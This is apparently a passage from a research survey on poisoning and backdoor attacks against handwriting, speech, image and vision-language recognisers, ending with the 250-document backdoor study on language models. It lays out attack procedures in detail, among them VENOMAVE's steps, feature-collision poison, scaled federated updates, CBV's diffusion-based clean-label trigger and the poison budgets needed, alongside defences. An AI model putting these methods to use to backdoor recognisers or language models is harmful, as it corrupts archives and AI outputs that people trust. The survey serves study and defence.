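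To measure the recognisers' true accuracy, annotators checked 1,900 test lines with suspected hyphenation problems. They found 415 correct, fixed 1,463 and couldn't settle 22. (The paper's text describes the 415 as faulty, but its results table lists them as correct.) The most common fault, in 623 lines, was that the transcription completed a word the writer had left incomplete at the end of the line. In 315 lines, part of a word was missing at the start. These lines were chosen because they looked suspicious, so the proportion of faulty ones is a poor guide to the corpus as a whole.

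The next table gives the CER for each training set. The last two columns use the same 1,878 settled lines and differ only in the reference text.

| Training lines | Recogniser | All test lines, original labels | Checked lines, original labels | Checked lines, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | PyLaia | 9.13% | 19.47% | 12.89% |
| All | TrOCR | 10.74% | 18.56% | 14.54% |
| Hyphenation filter | PyLaia | 9.71% | 18.39% | 13.12% |
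| Hyphenation filter | TrOCR | 11.48% | 19.42% | 15.17% |
| Length filter | PyLaia | 9.61% | 18.59% | 13.40% |
| Length filter | TrOCR | 11.59% | 19.62% | 15.24% |
| Early length filter | PyLaia | 9.41% | 18.21% | 13.03% |
| Early length filter | TrOCR | 11.04% | 19.11% | 14.32% |

Correcting the reference text lowered PyLaia's CER on the checked lines by about a third, with the recogniser unchanged. PyLaia was trained on thousands of lines with the same kind of fault, yet its output was closer to what was written on the page than to the faulty transcriptions. It had not learned a firm rule from the alignment errors, because they were scattered over the beginnings and ends of lines and sometimes conflicted with each other.

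TrOCR seems to have learned more of the pattern. When both recognisers were trained on all lines, its output matched the faulty labels slightly better than PyLaia's did and the corrected labels clearly worse. Jungo and colleagues observed that recognisers tend to complete words, especially after training on text with hardly any fragments, and TrOCR's decoder already modelled whole words before this training. The comparison rests on one figure for each recogniser, so it is suggestive at best.

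Measured against the corrected labels, five of the six versions trained on filtered data did worse than the same recogniser trained on all the data. The exception was TrOCR with the early length filter, which improved by 0.22 points. Jungo and colleagues say that the filtered sets did better than unfiltered sets of the same size, but their table doesn't include that comparison. They conclude that the harm from losing about a fifth of the data or more outweighed the benefit of cleaner labels. A discarded line usually had only a few wrong characters at one edge and dozens of correct ones.

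A curator who suspects tampering faces the same trade-off but can't use average CER to settle it, because a few falsified amounts of money would hardly change the average. Correcting suspect transcriptions instead of discarding them keeps the data but takes annotators' time.

### Accidental errors and chosen ones

None of these transcription errors came from an attacker. Researchers have planted triggers in recognisers of printed text, but nobody appears to have published an experiment on making a line recogniser misread chosen words by falsifying handwriting transcriptions. The evidence on natural errors can only suggest what such an attack would do.

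Random errors are spread over all words and writers, and are mostly inconsistent with each other. The Bullinger errors have a common cause but depend on where lines break. An attacker can pick one name and falsify it the same way every time. IAM's training lines contain roughly 55,000 words. If a surname occurred 40 times among them, in 40 different lines, making the same one-letter change in 21 of those lines would make the false spelling the more common one. This would alter 0.3% of the lines and about 0.04% of the words. If the recogniser then misread one letter of the name wherever it appeared, and the name were equally frequent in the test set, the CER would rise by about 0.015 percentage points, assuming five characters per word. That is too little to notice.

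It is unclear whether 21 changes would be enough, because the training data contains the same letter, correctly labelled, in thousands of other words. To learn the false spelling, the recogniser has to treat the letter differently in this one name. A purely local CTC network could hardly do that, since it would give similar outputs for similar strokes everywhere. A network with recurrent layers can use the neighbouring letters, and a decoder could learn which ending follows the beginning of the name. The recognisers that model language best may therefore be the easiest to teach a false name, though this is only an inference from how they work.

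Amounts of money are harder to target than names. An attacker who wants the recogniser to read every 7 as a 1 in prices but not in dates needs it to distinguish the two, and needs enough examples of both in the corpus. Transcribing every 7 as a 1 would avoid that difficulty, but any test on numbers would immediately reveal the error.

### A targeted attack on spoken digits

*VENOMAVE* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack on speech recognition in which the attacker chose both the input and the false output. The attack altered training recordings but left their transcriptions unchanged. Its goal was to make the recogniser transcribe one particular recording wrongly, such as an "eight" as "nine", without altering that recording.

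Their system was a hybrid, in which a neural network assigns each short stretch of audio, or frame, to a state (a small part of a word), and a second model joins the states into words. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Take the frames of the chosen "eight" and give each one a target state from "nine", following the pattern that is most typical of real nines.
2. For each of these frames, pick training frames that already belong to the target state.
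3. Alter the audio of the picked frames until their average, as represented in the network's second-to-last layer, is close to the chosen frame.
4. Train several substitute networks from scratch on the altered corpus, and repeat step 3 with them, for up to 20 rounds.

Step 3 works because the last layer is linear. If it assigns all the altered frames to the same state, it must also assign any point between them to that state. Step 4 is necessary because the victim will train a new network, and the altered recordings also affect that network's internal representation.

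On TIDIGITS, a corpus of spoken digit sequences, the attack succeeded for 26 of 30 chosen recordings (86.7%). The paper's figure of 0.17% is the share of audio altered, 25 seconds out of more than four hours, whereas a poisoning rate is usually the share of samples altered. Those 25 seconds came from an average of 388 poison samples. If each was a separate recording, the attack altered about 4.5% of the 8,623 training recordings, each only very briefly.

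The attacker didn't need to know much about the victim. The success rate was again 86.7% when the victim used a different network and recordings of entirely different speakers. It fell to 63.3% when the victim first trained on clean data and used the poisoned recordings only for fine-tuning. The attack succeeded less often when it replaced several digits at once, with a rate of 75% for two digits and 60% for three or four. It worked in 11 of 15 cases on a larger corpus of single words.

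Overall accuracy on TIDIGITS fell from 98.8% to 97.8% in the main experiment, so the error rate nearly doubled. With the largest of the other networks, accuracy didn't fall. People who listened to a selection of the altered recordings wrote down the original words 87% of the time, even though the attack set no limit on the added noise. A version that kept the noise closer to the threshold of hearing succeeded in only 43.3% of cases.

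Several features of the attack would suit handwriting. An attacker could alter a few columns in each of many line images and leave the transcriptions correct, so a second transcriber would find nothing wrong with the text. The attacker must also know the exact input in advance, which is less of an obstacle in an archive than in speech. A scanned manuscript that is already online will reach the recogniser as the same file the attacker downloaded, whereas nobody says a sentence in quite the same way twice. A new scan might weaken the attack, since success in the speech experiment fell from 86.7% to 73.3% when the chosen digit recordings were played through a loudspeaker in a real room.

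The speech attack may not carry over to handwriting, mainly because the recognisers differ in type. In the hybrid speech system, each training frame has a definite state that an attacker can exploit. A CTC line recogniser has only the transcription, and the symbol matched to a column can change as training alters the alignment. Aghakhani and colleagues tested their poisoned recordings on one system without such states, and 4 of the 11 attacks that had worked before also worked there. That system only had to pick one of 35 words for each recording, while a line recogniser for English has to produce text of any length from about 80 characters. Line recognisers also often start from a network trained on other material, and the speech attack was less reliable against systems that started this way.

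## Backdoors: added marks, writing styles and correctly labelled poison

The attack on spoken digits made a recogniser misread one recording that the attacker had chosen in advance, whereas a backdoor works on any input that contains its trigger, including pages that nobody has written yet. On MNIST, a single bright pixel in the corner of an image made a classifier give the attacker's answer more than 99% of the time, while its error on ordinary digits hardly changed. A handwriting style can also be a trigger, without any added mark. There is much less evidence for whole lines of text. One experiment planted a backdoor in a recogniser of printed text, and two recent studies of vision-language models did not test transcription.

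### How a trigger leaves ordinary accuracy intact

MNIST digits are bright on a black background, and the bottom right corner is always black. Take a simple classifier that tells sevens from ones by a weighted sum of the pixels. If the sum is *s*, it gives the digit 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), so a positive sum means 1 and a negative sum means 7. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight of the corner pixel is

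(*P* − *y*) × *x*

where *P* is the probability given to 1, *y* is 1 if the stored label is 1 and 0 if it is 7, and *x* is the brightness of the pixel. On every clean image *x* is 0, so the gradient is 0 too, and clean data never changes this weight.

An attacker now adds some sevens with a bright corner pixel (*x* = 1) and the label 1. Each gives a gradient of *P* − 1, which is negative, so training raises the pixel's weight. No clean image lowers it. Suppose the strokes of a 7 add up to −6, which gives the digit 1 a probability of about 0.25%. If the pixel's weight has grown to 12, the same 7 with the bright pixel has a sum of +6, and the probability of 1 is 99.75%. Without the bright pixel, the sum is still −6 and the classifier reads the 7 correctly.

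Early in training, when that weight is still close to zero, the poisoned sevens act like ordinary label flips and make the strokes of a 7 count as evidence for a 1. As the weight grows, the loss on these images shrinks, and so does their effect on the other weights. The attacker needs very few poisoned images, by the majority argument for label flips, because every image with the trigger has the attacker's label.

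The corner pixel changes each of this simple classifier's scores by a fixed amount, whatever digit is written, so the classifier could not learn to read every marked digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. The pixel would have to raise the score for 1 more than the score for 0, the score for 2 more than the score for 1, and so on up to 9, but also raise the score for 0 more than the score for 9, which is impossible. A network with hidden layers can learn such a rule because the pixel's effect can depend on the strokes.

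### BadNets on MNIST

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, tested whether a standard digit network learns rules like these. Their network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and read 99.5% of clean test digits correctly. They tried two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. The single-target attack aimed to make the network read one chosen digit as another when the trigger was present, and they tested all 90 possible pairs. The all-to-all attack aimed to make it read every digit with the trigger as the next one up.

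To poison the training set, they picked images at random and added copies with the trigger and a false label, keeping the originals. The training set could therefore contain the same 7 twice, once labelled 7 and once with a bright corner and the label 1. The trigger was the only difference between the two images.

| Network | Error on clean digits | Triggered digits that did not get the attacker's label |
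|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 0.50% | – |
| Single-target, worst of 90 pairs | at most 0.17 points above the clean network | 0.09% |
| All-to-all | 0.48% | 0.56% |

In some of the single-target runs, the backdoored network's error on clean digits was slightly lower than the clean network's. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the all-to-all networks that seemed to detect only the trigger.

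Adding more poisoned images made the backdoor more reliable and raised the error on clean digits. The attack still worked when images with the trigger made up 10% of the training set, which for MNIST means about 6,700 added copies.

Gu and colleagues obtained these results with a stronger attacker than someone who only contributes samples. They assumed that the victim pays an outside party to train the network, and in some runs they changed the learning rate or batch size to make training converge, which a contributor could not do. The poison is also easy for a person to spot, because the digits stay legible and their labels are false.

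In another experiment, the researchers tested whether a backdoor survives when someone adapts a downloaded network to a new task. They planted one in a network for American traffic signs, then retrained its last three layers on clean Swedish signs. The adapted network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a network without a backdoor, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The trigger no longer produced one chosen answer, but it still caused errors after retraining on clean data. Handwriting projects often start from a downloaded recogniser, so they could inherit a backdoor in the same way. However, the convolutional layers kept their old weights, and retraining them as well might weaken the backdoor further.

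### Invisible characters in printed lines

A backdoor can make a line recogniser insert invisible characters as well as output the wrong class. Conti, Farronato and colleagues (2023) trained a recogniser to do this in *Invisible Threats*. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some that take up no space on the screen. When a certain mark appears next to the letter "a", the backdoored recogniser outputs "a" followed by one of these characters. The text looks perfect to a proofreader, but software that processes it afterwards may fail. In earlier work cited in the paper, Google Translate turned "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you" when the English contained invisible characters. An archive search might miss a surname stored with such a character in the middle.

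Conti and colleagues generated 5,000 images of printed lines from Shakespeare in more than 100 fonts. They trained Calamari, an open-source recogniser that combines convolutional and recurrent layers with a CTC loss. Each trigger was a small grey or coloured mark, placed on top of a letter "a" or just to its right. They trained three models for each combination of the four triggers and five poisoning rates (0, 5, 20, 50 and 100%), making 60 models in total.

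Their success rate is not the usual one. It averages two percentages:

score = (*T* + (100 − *C*)) / 2

Here *T* is the percentage of triggers that produced the invisible character, and *C* is the CER on the same lines after removing any invisible characters. A clean recogniser never outputs the invisible character and reads the letters well, so *T* is 0 and *C* is close to 0. It therefore scores about 50% despite having no backdoor. Solving for *T* gives *T* = 2 × score − 100 + *C*, and the next table shows the results for two values of *C*.

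| Reported score | Triggers that worked if the text is perfect | Triggers that worked if the CER is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 10% |
| 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 90% | 80% | 90% |

The best score, about 90%, therefore means that roughly 80% of the triggers worked if the rest of the text was perfect, which is still a strong result.

Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile. It reports 40% success at a poisoning rate of 20%, which is less than a recogniser with no backdoor would score. This may be the share of triggers that worked, which would correspond to a score of about 70%. According to the conclusion, success is more than 80% with 40% of the samples poisoned and 90% with more than 60% poisoned, but neither 40% nor 60% is among the tested rates. These figures may come from a curve drawn between the tested points. The only tested rate above 60% is 100%, so the 90% score presumably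 comes from recognisers that were trained only on poisoned lines.

At a rate of 100%, if every "a" in those lines had the mark, the recogniser could have learned to add the invisible character after any "a", marked or not, which would not be a backdoor. The CER on clean lines would hardly settle the question, because an extra character after every "a" would add only six or seven points in English text, and the CER rose slightly with the poisoning rate while staying below 20% throughout. The results at 20% and 50% avoid this problem because the recogniser also saw lines without the trigger.

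A mark to the right of the letter worked better than one on top of it. This makes sense for a CTC recogniser, because a mark beside the letter has its own image columns for the extra character, while a mark on top shares the letter's columns. The attack also worked better in italic fonts than in bold ones, probably because thick strokes obscure the mark. In joined handwriting, the space to the right of a letter often contains the stroke joining it to the next, so results from printed fonts may not carry over well.

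An attacker who supplies the finished recogniser can use any poisoning rate, but one who contributes lines to a corpus cannot expect to supply half of it. This poison is also easy to find in a corpus, because a short program that lists every distinct character in the transcriptions would show the invisible one. Replacing one ordinary digit with another would not add a character to that list, but Conti and colleagues did not try to change visible text.

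### Chosen writers as the trigger

An attacker can easily add a trigger mark to a form they fill in, but adding one to a letter that has been in an archive for 200 years is harder. However, a trigger can be any feature that the recogniser can detect. Because handwriting differs from one writer to the next, a writing style could serve as the trigger without any added mark.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) used a version of EMNIST's digits that records who wrote each image, with 3,383 writers and about 100 images per writer. The attacker wanted a classifier to read the sevens of chosen writers as ones, and did not care how it read anyone else's sevens. With 30 chosen writers, the attacker had about 300 falsely labelled images.

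In this experiment, every writer's data stayed on a separate device. In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current weights to 30 randomly selected devices, each device trains on its own images, and the server adds the average of their changes to the shared weights. If all 30 devices hold the same number of images, a single attacker contributes one thirtieth of the average. Sun and colleagues let the attacker cancel this dilution. The attacker first trains weights *w*\* that contain the backdoor, then sends

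30 × (*w*\* − *w*)

where *w* stands for the current weights. After averaging, the shared weights are *w*\* plus the changes from the honest devices, which are small once training has nearly finished. This goes beyond data poisoning, because the attacker also multiplies the result of training by 30. Someone who only contributes images to an ordinary corpus has no way to do that.

Even with this advantage, the attacker had to take part often. Sun and colleagues compared an attacker who took part in every round (equivalent to 3.3% of all devices) with one who took part in every tenth round (0.33%), and concluded that the backdoor becomes less effective when attackers control less than 1% of devices. The backdoor was also harder to plant for 50 writers than for 10. More writers meant more styles to learn, and honest devices could hold correctly labelled sevens by the chosen writers, which counteracted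 the attack.

The server can also limit the size of each device's change, measured as the length of the vector of weight changes. In most rounds, 90% of the honest changes were smaller than 2. Shrinking every change larger than 3 down to 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little random noise to the weights helped.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports a similar result on EMNIST. With a limit of 5 and a little noise, the backdoor's success rate fell to 16%, and ordinary accuracy stayed close to 90%. Adding enough noise to give each user a formal privacy guarantee lowered ordinary accuracy to 62%.

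Limiting the size of updates works here because the attack depends on an unusually large update. It does not detect wrong labels, and it has no direct counterpart when one curator trains centrally on the corpus.

### Swedish sevens

The chosen writers in Sun's experiment wrote digits much like everyone else's, so sevens from honest users kept correcting the classifier. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, looked for a style that honest users rarely use. They took sevens from ARDIS, a collection of digits that priests wrote in Swedish church records in the 19th and 20th centuries, and labelled them as ones. To check that this writing was unusual for the classifier, they modelled the features that a network trained on MNIST computes from ordinary digits. Under this model, the Swedish digits were far less probable than MNIST's test images.

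The attacker used 66 of the 660 sevens in the ARDIS training set, with false labels, and 100 ordinary EMNIST images. The rest of the data was 341,873 images on 3,383 devices, with 30 devices taking part in each round. The classifier was already 88% accurate when the attack began. In the simplest version, the attacker trained on the 166 images just as an honest user would and sent back the result unchanged. This is pure data poisoning, unlike the attack by Sun and colleagues.

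The 66 false sevens make up only 0.02% of all the images, but in the main tests of defences they were about 0.2% of what the classifier trained on. The attacker took part in one round in ten, and ten rounds use about 30,000 images. A randomly selected device would take part only once in about 113 rounds. An attacker who added the same 66 images to an ordinary corpus would have roughly a tenth of this influence per pass through the data, so the experiment does not show that 0.02% is enough in an ordinary corpus.

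Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on photographs and on text. They report that, across all five tasks, it works when 0.5% to 1% of users are attackers. The attack was less successful when honest users also had correctly labelled examples of the rare style, but it remained fairly strong when they held half of those examples. This suggests that curators can weaken such attacks by including plenty of correctly transcribed examples of rare styles.

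They also give a mathematical argument for choosing rare inputs. Take one layer of a network and write **x** for the layer's input on a given image. The attacker wants to change the layer's weights by an amount Δ so that

Δ**x** = 0 for every clean image, and Δ**x** = the change needed for the false answer on every target image

Such a Δ exists if no image's **x** is a weighted sum of the others. If a target image is very similar to a clean one, Δ has to be large to treat the two differently. Unusual images are therefore easier targets, because they need a smaller Δ. But the condition on **x** can hold only if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are images, and no layer of a small digit network has 341,873 inputs. The theorem explains why rare styles make good targets, but it does not guarantee a perfect backdoor in a real digit classifier.

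Filtering out unusual contributions can also remove honest ones. On photographs, Wang and colleagues tested Krum, a rule that keeps only the update most similar to the others. The attacker was teaching the classifier to label a certain airline's aeroplanes as trucks, while some honest users had correctly labelled pictures of the same aeroplanes. Krum rejected the attacker's updates in this simple version of the attack, but it also rejected every update from those honest users. Similarly, a filter that removes unusual handwriting from a corpus could block an attack but also remove the samples that the recogniser needs to read an uncommon script or an old-fashioned hand.

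In an archive, a style trigger would not require access to the pages the recogniser reads later. If one clerk kept a parish's accounts for decades, transcribing all the clerk's sevens as ones in the training lines might cause errors in every later volume. Nobody seems to have tested this on whole lines. The transcriptions would also be plainly wrong, so a second transcriber could catch them.

### Poison with correct labels

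Checking labels against images does not detect poisoned samples that are correctly labelled. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how an attacker can use such samples to make a network misclassify one chosen image, called the target. The attack has no trigger and works only on the target. All their experiments used photographs.

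A network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer bases its answer on those. The attacker picks a target image *t*, for instance a 7 that should come out as a 1, and an ordinary image *b* of a 1. The poison image is the *x* that minimises

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

where *f* gives the features and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is small when the network computes almost the same features for the poison as for the target. The second is small when the poison still looks like *b*. The result looks like a 1 to a person, who correctly labels it 1, but to the network it resembles the target. Shafahi and colleagues call this a feature collision.

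As a simplified example, suppose a classifier uses a single feature to tell ones from sevens. Ones usually have a value near 0, most sevens lie between 8 and 12, and the boundary is at 5. The target is an odd-looking 7 with a value of 6. The attacker makes an image that looks like a 1 and is labelled 1, but has a value of 6.2. Training has to move the boundary above 6.2, say to 7, to classify this image correctly. The other sevens are still on the correct side, but the target is now classified as a 1.

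This assumes that the features do not change. In the first experiment they stayed fixed because Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large network, already trained on other photographs, to tell dogs from fish. They had 900 training photographs of each and added one poison image. They repeated the attack with 1,099 different targets, and it succeeded every time. Average accuracy on other photographs fell by 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The conditions favoured the attacker, however. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit only 1,801 images, so it could fit the poison image whatever the others looked like. The attacker also knew the network's weights.

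When the whole network can change, a single poison image fails. In the example with one feature, the early layers learn to give the poison a value near 0, like other images of its class, and the boundary stays at 5. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues found that after training, the poison image was back among the images of its own class and the network still classified the target correctly.

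They then used 50 poison images (0.1% of CIFAR-10's training set), each made from a different original, so that the network could not easily find one feature that distinguished them all from the target. They also blended a copy of the target into each one at 30% opacity. With these changes, the attack made the network mistake a chosen bird for a dog in about 60% of trials. When the goal was to make the network classify an aeroplane as a frog, the attack succeeded with 53% of randomly chosen targets and 70% of those that the network had been least sure about. The network had already learned from clean data and trained for only ten more epochs, so the result does not show how well the attack would work against a network trained from scratch.

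The attack on spoken digits used the same principle, but with recordings instead of photographs. For handwriting, the blended copy would probably be the weak point. A faint 7 behind a 1 on plain paper would look like a grey shadow, whereas a faint bird is hard to see in a photograph of a dog. Converting the scan to pure black and white might also erase the 7. The shadow could be mistaken for ink showing through from the other side of the page, which occurs in genuine manuscripts. However, an archive that retrains only the last layer of a downloaded recogniser on a small set of images would be closer to the dog and fish experiment, where one image was enough.

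### Vision-language models

Vision-language models write free text, so a backdoor can make them do more than confuse two classes. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares 12 attacks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B belongs to the family that Almarshad and colleagues fine-tuned on KHATT and Muharaf. The benchmark adds about 1% of poisoned samples to clean training data made up of 20,000 image captions, questions about pictures and longer dialogues.

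The next table shows how often three kinds of trigger produced three results. In a refusal, the model declines to answer. In an insertion, it answers normally and then adds the attacker's text. In a substitution, it answers normally except that it replaces one concept with another.

| Model | Trigger | Refusal | Insertion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Words in the instruction | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.0% |
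| LLaVA | Small patch in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA | Pattern blended into the image | 97.3% | 93.5% | 70.2% |
| Qwen | Words in the instruction | 99.9% | 100.0% | 77.5% |
| Qwen | Small patch in the image | 5.2% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| Qwen | Pattern blended into the image | 64.3% | 29.9% | 36.3% |

The small patch, the closest equivalent to the bright pixel on MNIST, hardly worked. Its substitution figures overstate its effect, because the same substitution happened without the trigger in 11.2% of LLaVA's answers and 7.9% of Qwen's. A small patch can get lost in a large image, and 1% poison may be too little for it to work. Trigger words in the instruction worked almost every time, except for substitutions.

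Image triggers matter more for transcription, because an archive usually writes one instruction for all its pages, so a person who supplies a page controls only the image. Substitution is the attack most like a falsified transcription, since the attacker would want fluent text with one wrong name or amount. It was the hardest result to achieve with words in the instruction, and for Qwen a blended pattern in the image achieved it only about a third of the time. These percentages give only a rough idea of the risk, because replacing one amount with another is a different task from replacing one object in a picture's description.

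Other attacks assume that the attacker controls the fine-tuning. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes two, TrojVLM and VLOOD, which plant backdoors in models that generate text from images. The attacker does not need the model's original training data, so someone could take a published model, add a backdoor and upload it again. Checking the victim's own corpus would not reveal the backdoor, because the poison was never in it.

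In the poisoned samples that BackdoorVLM uses for most of its attacks, the text does not fit the image, so a person could find them by comparing the two. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CBV*, adapted clean-label poisoning to remove this mismatch. The attacker publishes a dataset in which every caption is still correct for its image, and knows nothing about the model that someone will later train on it. The attack has four steps:

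1. Using CLIP, a public model that measures how well an image and a text match, compute one faint pattern that lowers the match for many different images. This pattern is the trigger.
2. Add the trigger to a picture of the attacker's target, such as a dog.
3. Take an ordinary training image, such as one of people, and find the region that matters most to a separate image classifier.
4. Redraw that region with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step, steer the result towards CLIP's features for the triggered picture and its caption.

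The poisoned image should still look natural and keep its original caption, but it contains features of the triggered picture. A model trained on many such images learns to connect those features with the caption. The trigger alone should then make the model produce the caption's content, whatever the picture shows. Guo and colleagues tested four models, including LLaVA-1.5 and a Qwen model, and report a success rate of more than 80% with normal performance on images without the trigger.

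BackdoorVLM and CBV both use image captions and questions about pictures, and neither tests transcription. The difference matters especially for CBV, which redraws the most important part of an image and relies on the caption remaining true. A caption such as "people on a beach" can stay true after a lot of redrawing. In an image of a handwritten line, the most important part is the writing, and changing a few strokes can turn one letter into another, making the stored transcription wrong. An attacker could redraw the paper around the letters instead, but it is unknown whether a model would learn a backdoor from that.

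## How many tampered samples are enough, and how many are provably too few

An attacker may need a roughly fixed number of tampered samples to plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, however large the corpus is, but usually has to control a certain share of the corpus to lower overall accuracy. In language models, about 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor, even when they made up less than 0.0002% of the training text. With one training method, inserting 500 samples provably cannot change the predictions for at least half of the handwritten digits in MNIST's test set, whatever those samples contain. Nobody seems to have published such a proof for whole lines of handwriting.

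### Number or share

The table puts the main earlier experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Goal | Data | Model | Tampered share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and colleagues | none (random labels) | MNIST | convolutional network | about 89% of labels wrong | accuracy still 91% |
| Biggio and colleagues | lower accuracy | 100 MNIST digits, two classes | linear SVM | 1% | error up from 2–5% to 15–20% |
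| Lu and colleagues | lower accuracy | MNIST | convolutional network | 2.9% | error up from 0.87% to 6.74% |
| Pratap and colleagues | none (random deletions) | IAM lines | CTC network | 10% of characters | CER up from 5.4% to 7.7% |
| Gu and colleagues | backdoor, added mark | MNIST | convolutional network | 10% was enough | over 99% success in the main runs |
| Wang and colleagues | backdoor, rare style | EMNIST and Swedish sevens | digit network, federated | 0.5–1% of users | backdoor worked |
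| Conti and colleagues | backdoor, invisible character | printed lines | CTC network | 20% | probably about 40% of marks worked |
| Shafahi and colleagues | one chosen image | dog and fish photographs | last layer only | 0.06% (one image) | worked every time |
| Shafahi and colleagues | one chosen image | CIFAR-10 photographs | whole network, briefly retrained | 0.1% (50 images) | about 60% success for one pair of classes |
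| Aghakhani and colleagues | one chosen recording | spoken digits | hybrid speech recogniser | about 4.5% of recordings | 86.7% success |

The shares range from 0.06% to 89%, mostly because the goals differ. In the earlier example of a bright corner pixel, only images with the trigger change that pixel's weight. If *m* such images each appear once per epoch, in batches of *B*, the total change to the weight over one epoch is about

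learning rate × *m* × *g* / *B*

where *g* is the average size of their gradient. The number of clean images does not appear in this formula. Adding clean data only makes the epoch longer. A flipped label without a trigger has to outweigh the correctly labelled images of a similar shape, so its effect depends on the ratio between them.

The formula assumes a fixed number of epochs. If training stops after a fixed number of updates instead, it uses each tampered image less often when the corpus is larger, so the share of tampered images matters again.

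In language models, too, general damage depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage grew as a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number, drifted during training and rose with model size. This differs from the ε² growth expected from a simple argument, under which halving the poisoned share would leave a quarter of the damage. The argument is that the poison shifts the weights in proportion to ε, and that near its minimum the loss rises only with the square of a small shift.

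Halder and colleagues reproduce such exponents in a regression model whose data contain rare extreme values. For one choice of how rare these are, the exponent is 0.6 when the number of weights grows along with the data, so a tenfold cut in poison would reduce the damage by a factor of about 4. With the same rarity but plentiful data, the exponent is 4/3, and the same cut would reduce the damage by a factor of about 22. Even general damage therefore depends on more than the share of poisoned samples.

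### The same one percent at different sizes

Most papers state the attacker's budget as a percentage. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested whether that is enough to compare attacks. They used CIFAR-10 photographs and four clean-label attacks:

- Feature collision is the attack by Shafahi and colleagues.
- Convex polytope surrounds the chosen image's features with those of several poison images.
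- The clean-label backdoor adds a patch to images that the attacker has first distorted, so that the network relies more on the patch.
- The hidden-trigger backdoor uses poison images without a visible patch, whose features resemble those of patched images.

The poisoned share of the training set stayed at 1% as the set grew from 500 to 50,000 images. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

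| Training images | Poison images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 80% | 43% | 68% | 62% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Each attack ran under the conditions of its original paper, so the results can be compared only within a column. The clean-label backdoor hardly worked with 200 poison images and usually worked with 400, which suggests that it needs a minimum number. Convex polytope, by contrast, lost most of its effect as the set grew.

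The same number of poison samples can succeed in a small training set and usually fail in a larger one. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested four attacks in the same setting, retraining only the last layer of a network. One of the attacks, feature collision, succeeded 93% of the time with 250 poison images among 2,500, but only 14% of the time with 250 among 25,000. This attack adds no trigger to the image it targets, so the extra clean images probably included many that resembled that image and pulled the decision boundary back.

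Test conditions mattered at least as much as size. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time under its original conditions, but only 4% when the victim used ResNet-18, a more modern network, and 7% when the victim submitted a mirror image of the chosen photograph. When the researchers trained with a standard optimiser and random crops and flips, the four attacks' success rates fell from 92% to 51%, 88% to 12%, 86% to 1% and 69% to 11%. (The paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12% for convex polytope.) Pages of handwriting are not mirrored in practice, but a new scan or a different crop also changes the image.

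Training from scratch made these attacks much harder. With 500 poison images in all of CIFAR-10, none of the four succeeded more than 3% of the time, though a newer attack called Witches' Brew reached 26%. Bullseye Polytope, another newer attack, succeeded 85% of the time with 25 poison images among 2,500 when only the last layer was trained on the poisoned data and the attacker knew the network. Against unknown networks, its success rate fell to 8.5%. A project that adapts a public recogniser gives the attacker both advantages, a known network and limited retraining.

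Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked how much of a scraped dataset might come from one source. No single source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 Google Images results for any CIFAR-10 class. A handwriting corpus can depend on far fewer people. Muharaf, for example, had three transcribers.

### The 250-document study

The best evidence for a fixed number of poisoned samples comes from text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

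Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or pieces of words). The backdoor was meant to make the model output gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the output was visibly gibberish.

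The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

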